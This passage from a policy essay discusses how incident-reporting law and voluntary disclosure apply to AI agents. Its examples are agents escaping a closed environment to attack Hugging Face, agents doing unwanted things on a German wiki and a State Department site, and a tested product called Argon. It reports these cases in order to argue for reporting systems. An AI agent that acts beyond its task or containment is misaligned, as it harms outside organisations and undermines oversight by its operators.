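The counterargument is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face. But the Act defines that phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a closed environment, so it can say that it never conducted a real-world test. It would be odd for a company to benefit from failing to contain its agents, but the wording gives the argument some support, and a court might have to settle the question.

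The exclusion would help Google much less with what happened in October. Argon was probably already on sale when Trajectory Labs tested it, and a customer's test doesn't turn a released product back into a research project. Google would do better to argue that nothing reportable happened.

### Incidents below the legal thresholds

High thresholds keep regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but they also exclude most of what has happened so far. The incident on the German wiki took up a moderator's time. Willison quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website, none of which were processed. None of these events, or those of October, killed anyone or destroyed a building. But an authority that received reports of all of them would have noticed months ago that agents with harmless tasks were doing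 unwanted things on other people's websites.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots and others can report aviation near misses. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar system for AI would suit a company like Trajectory Labs, which had something useful to report and some reason to fear the consequences. The system would need to exclude deliberate attacks, and reporting to it shouldn't replace notifying the victim.

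Neely is more optimistic about voluntary disclosure. In the nineteenth century, insurers paid for Lloyd's Register to inspect ships long before governments regulated them, and fire insurers funded an electrical testing laboratory in 1894. Neely thinks AI incident reports could also precede laws and shape them. In October, both sides stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish.

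That is plausible for Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, because each had records that could contradict the other. It doesn't work for the Canadian archive, where no operator has come forward. It works poorly for Google, because neither organisation can see what Google's monitoring detected or what its engineers changed.

According to Neely, Epoch AI has proposed three minimum standards for testers: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. The reporting standard would be more useful if it specified who must be told. It could require testers to notify the affected organisation immediately and the provider within two days, and to state in their public report when they told the provider and whether it answered. Readers would then know whether the provider had been asked, even if it kept its customers' data confidential.
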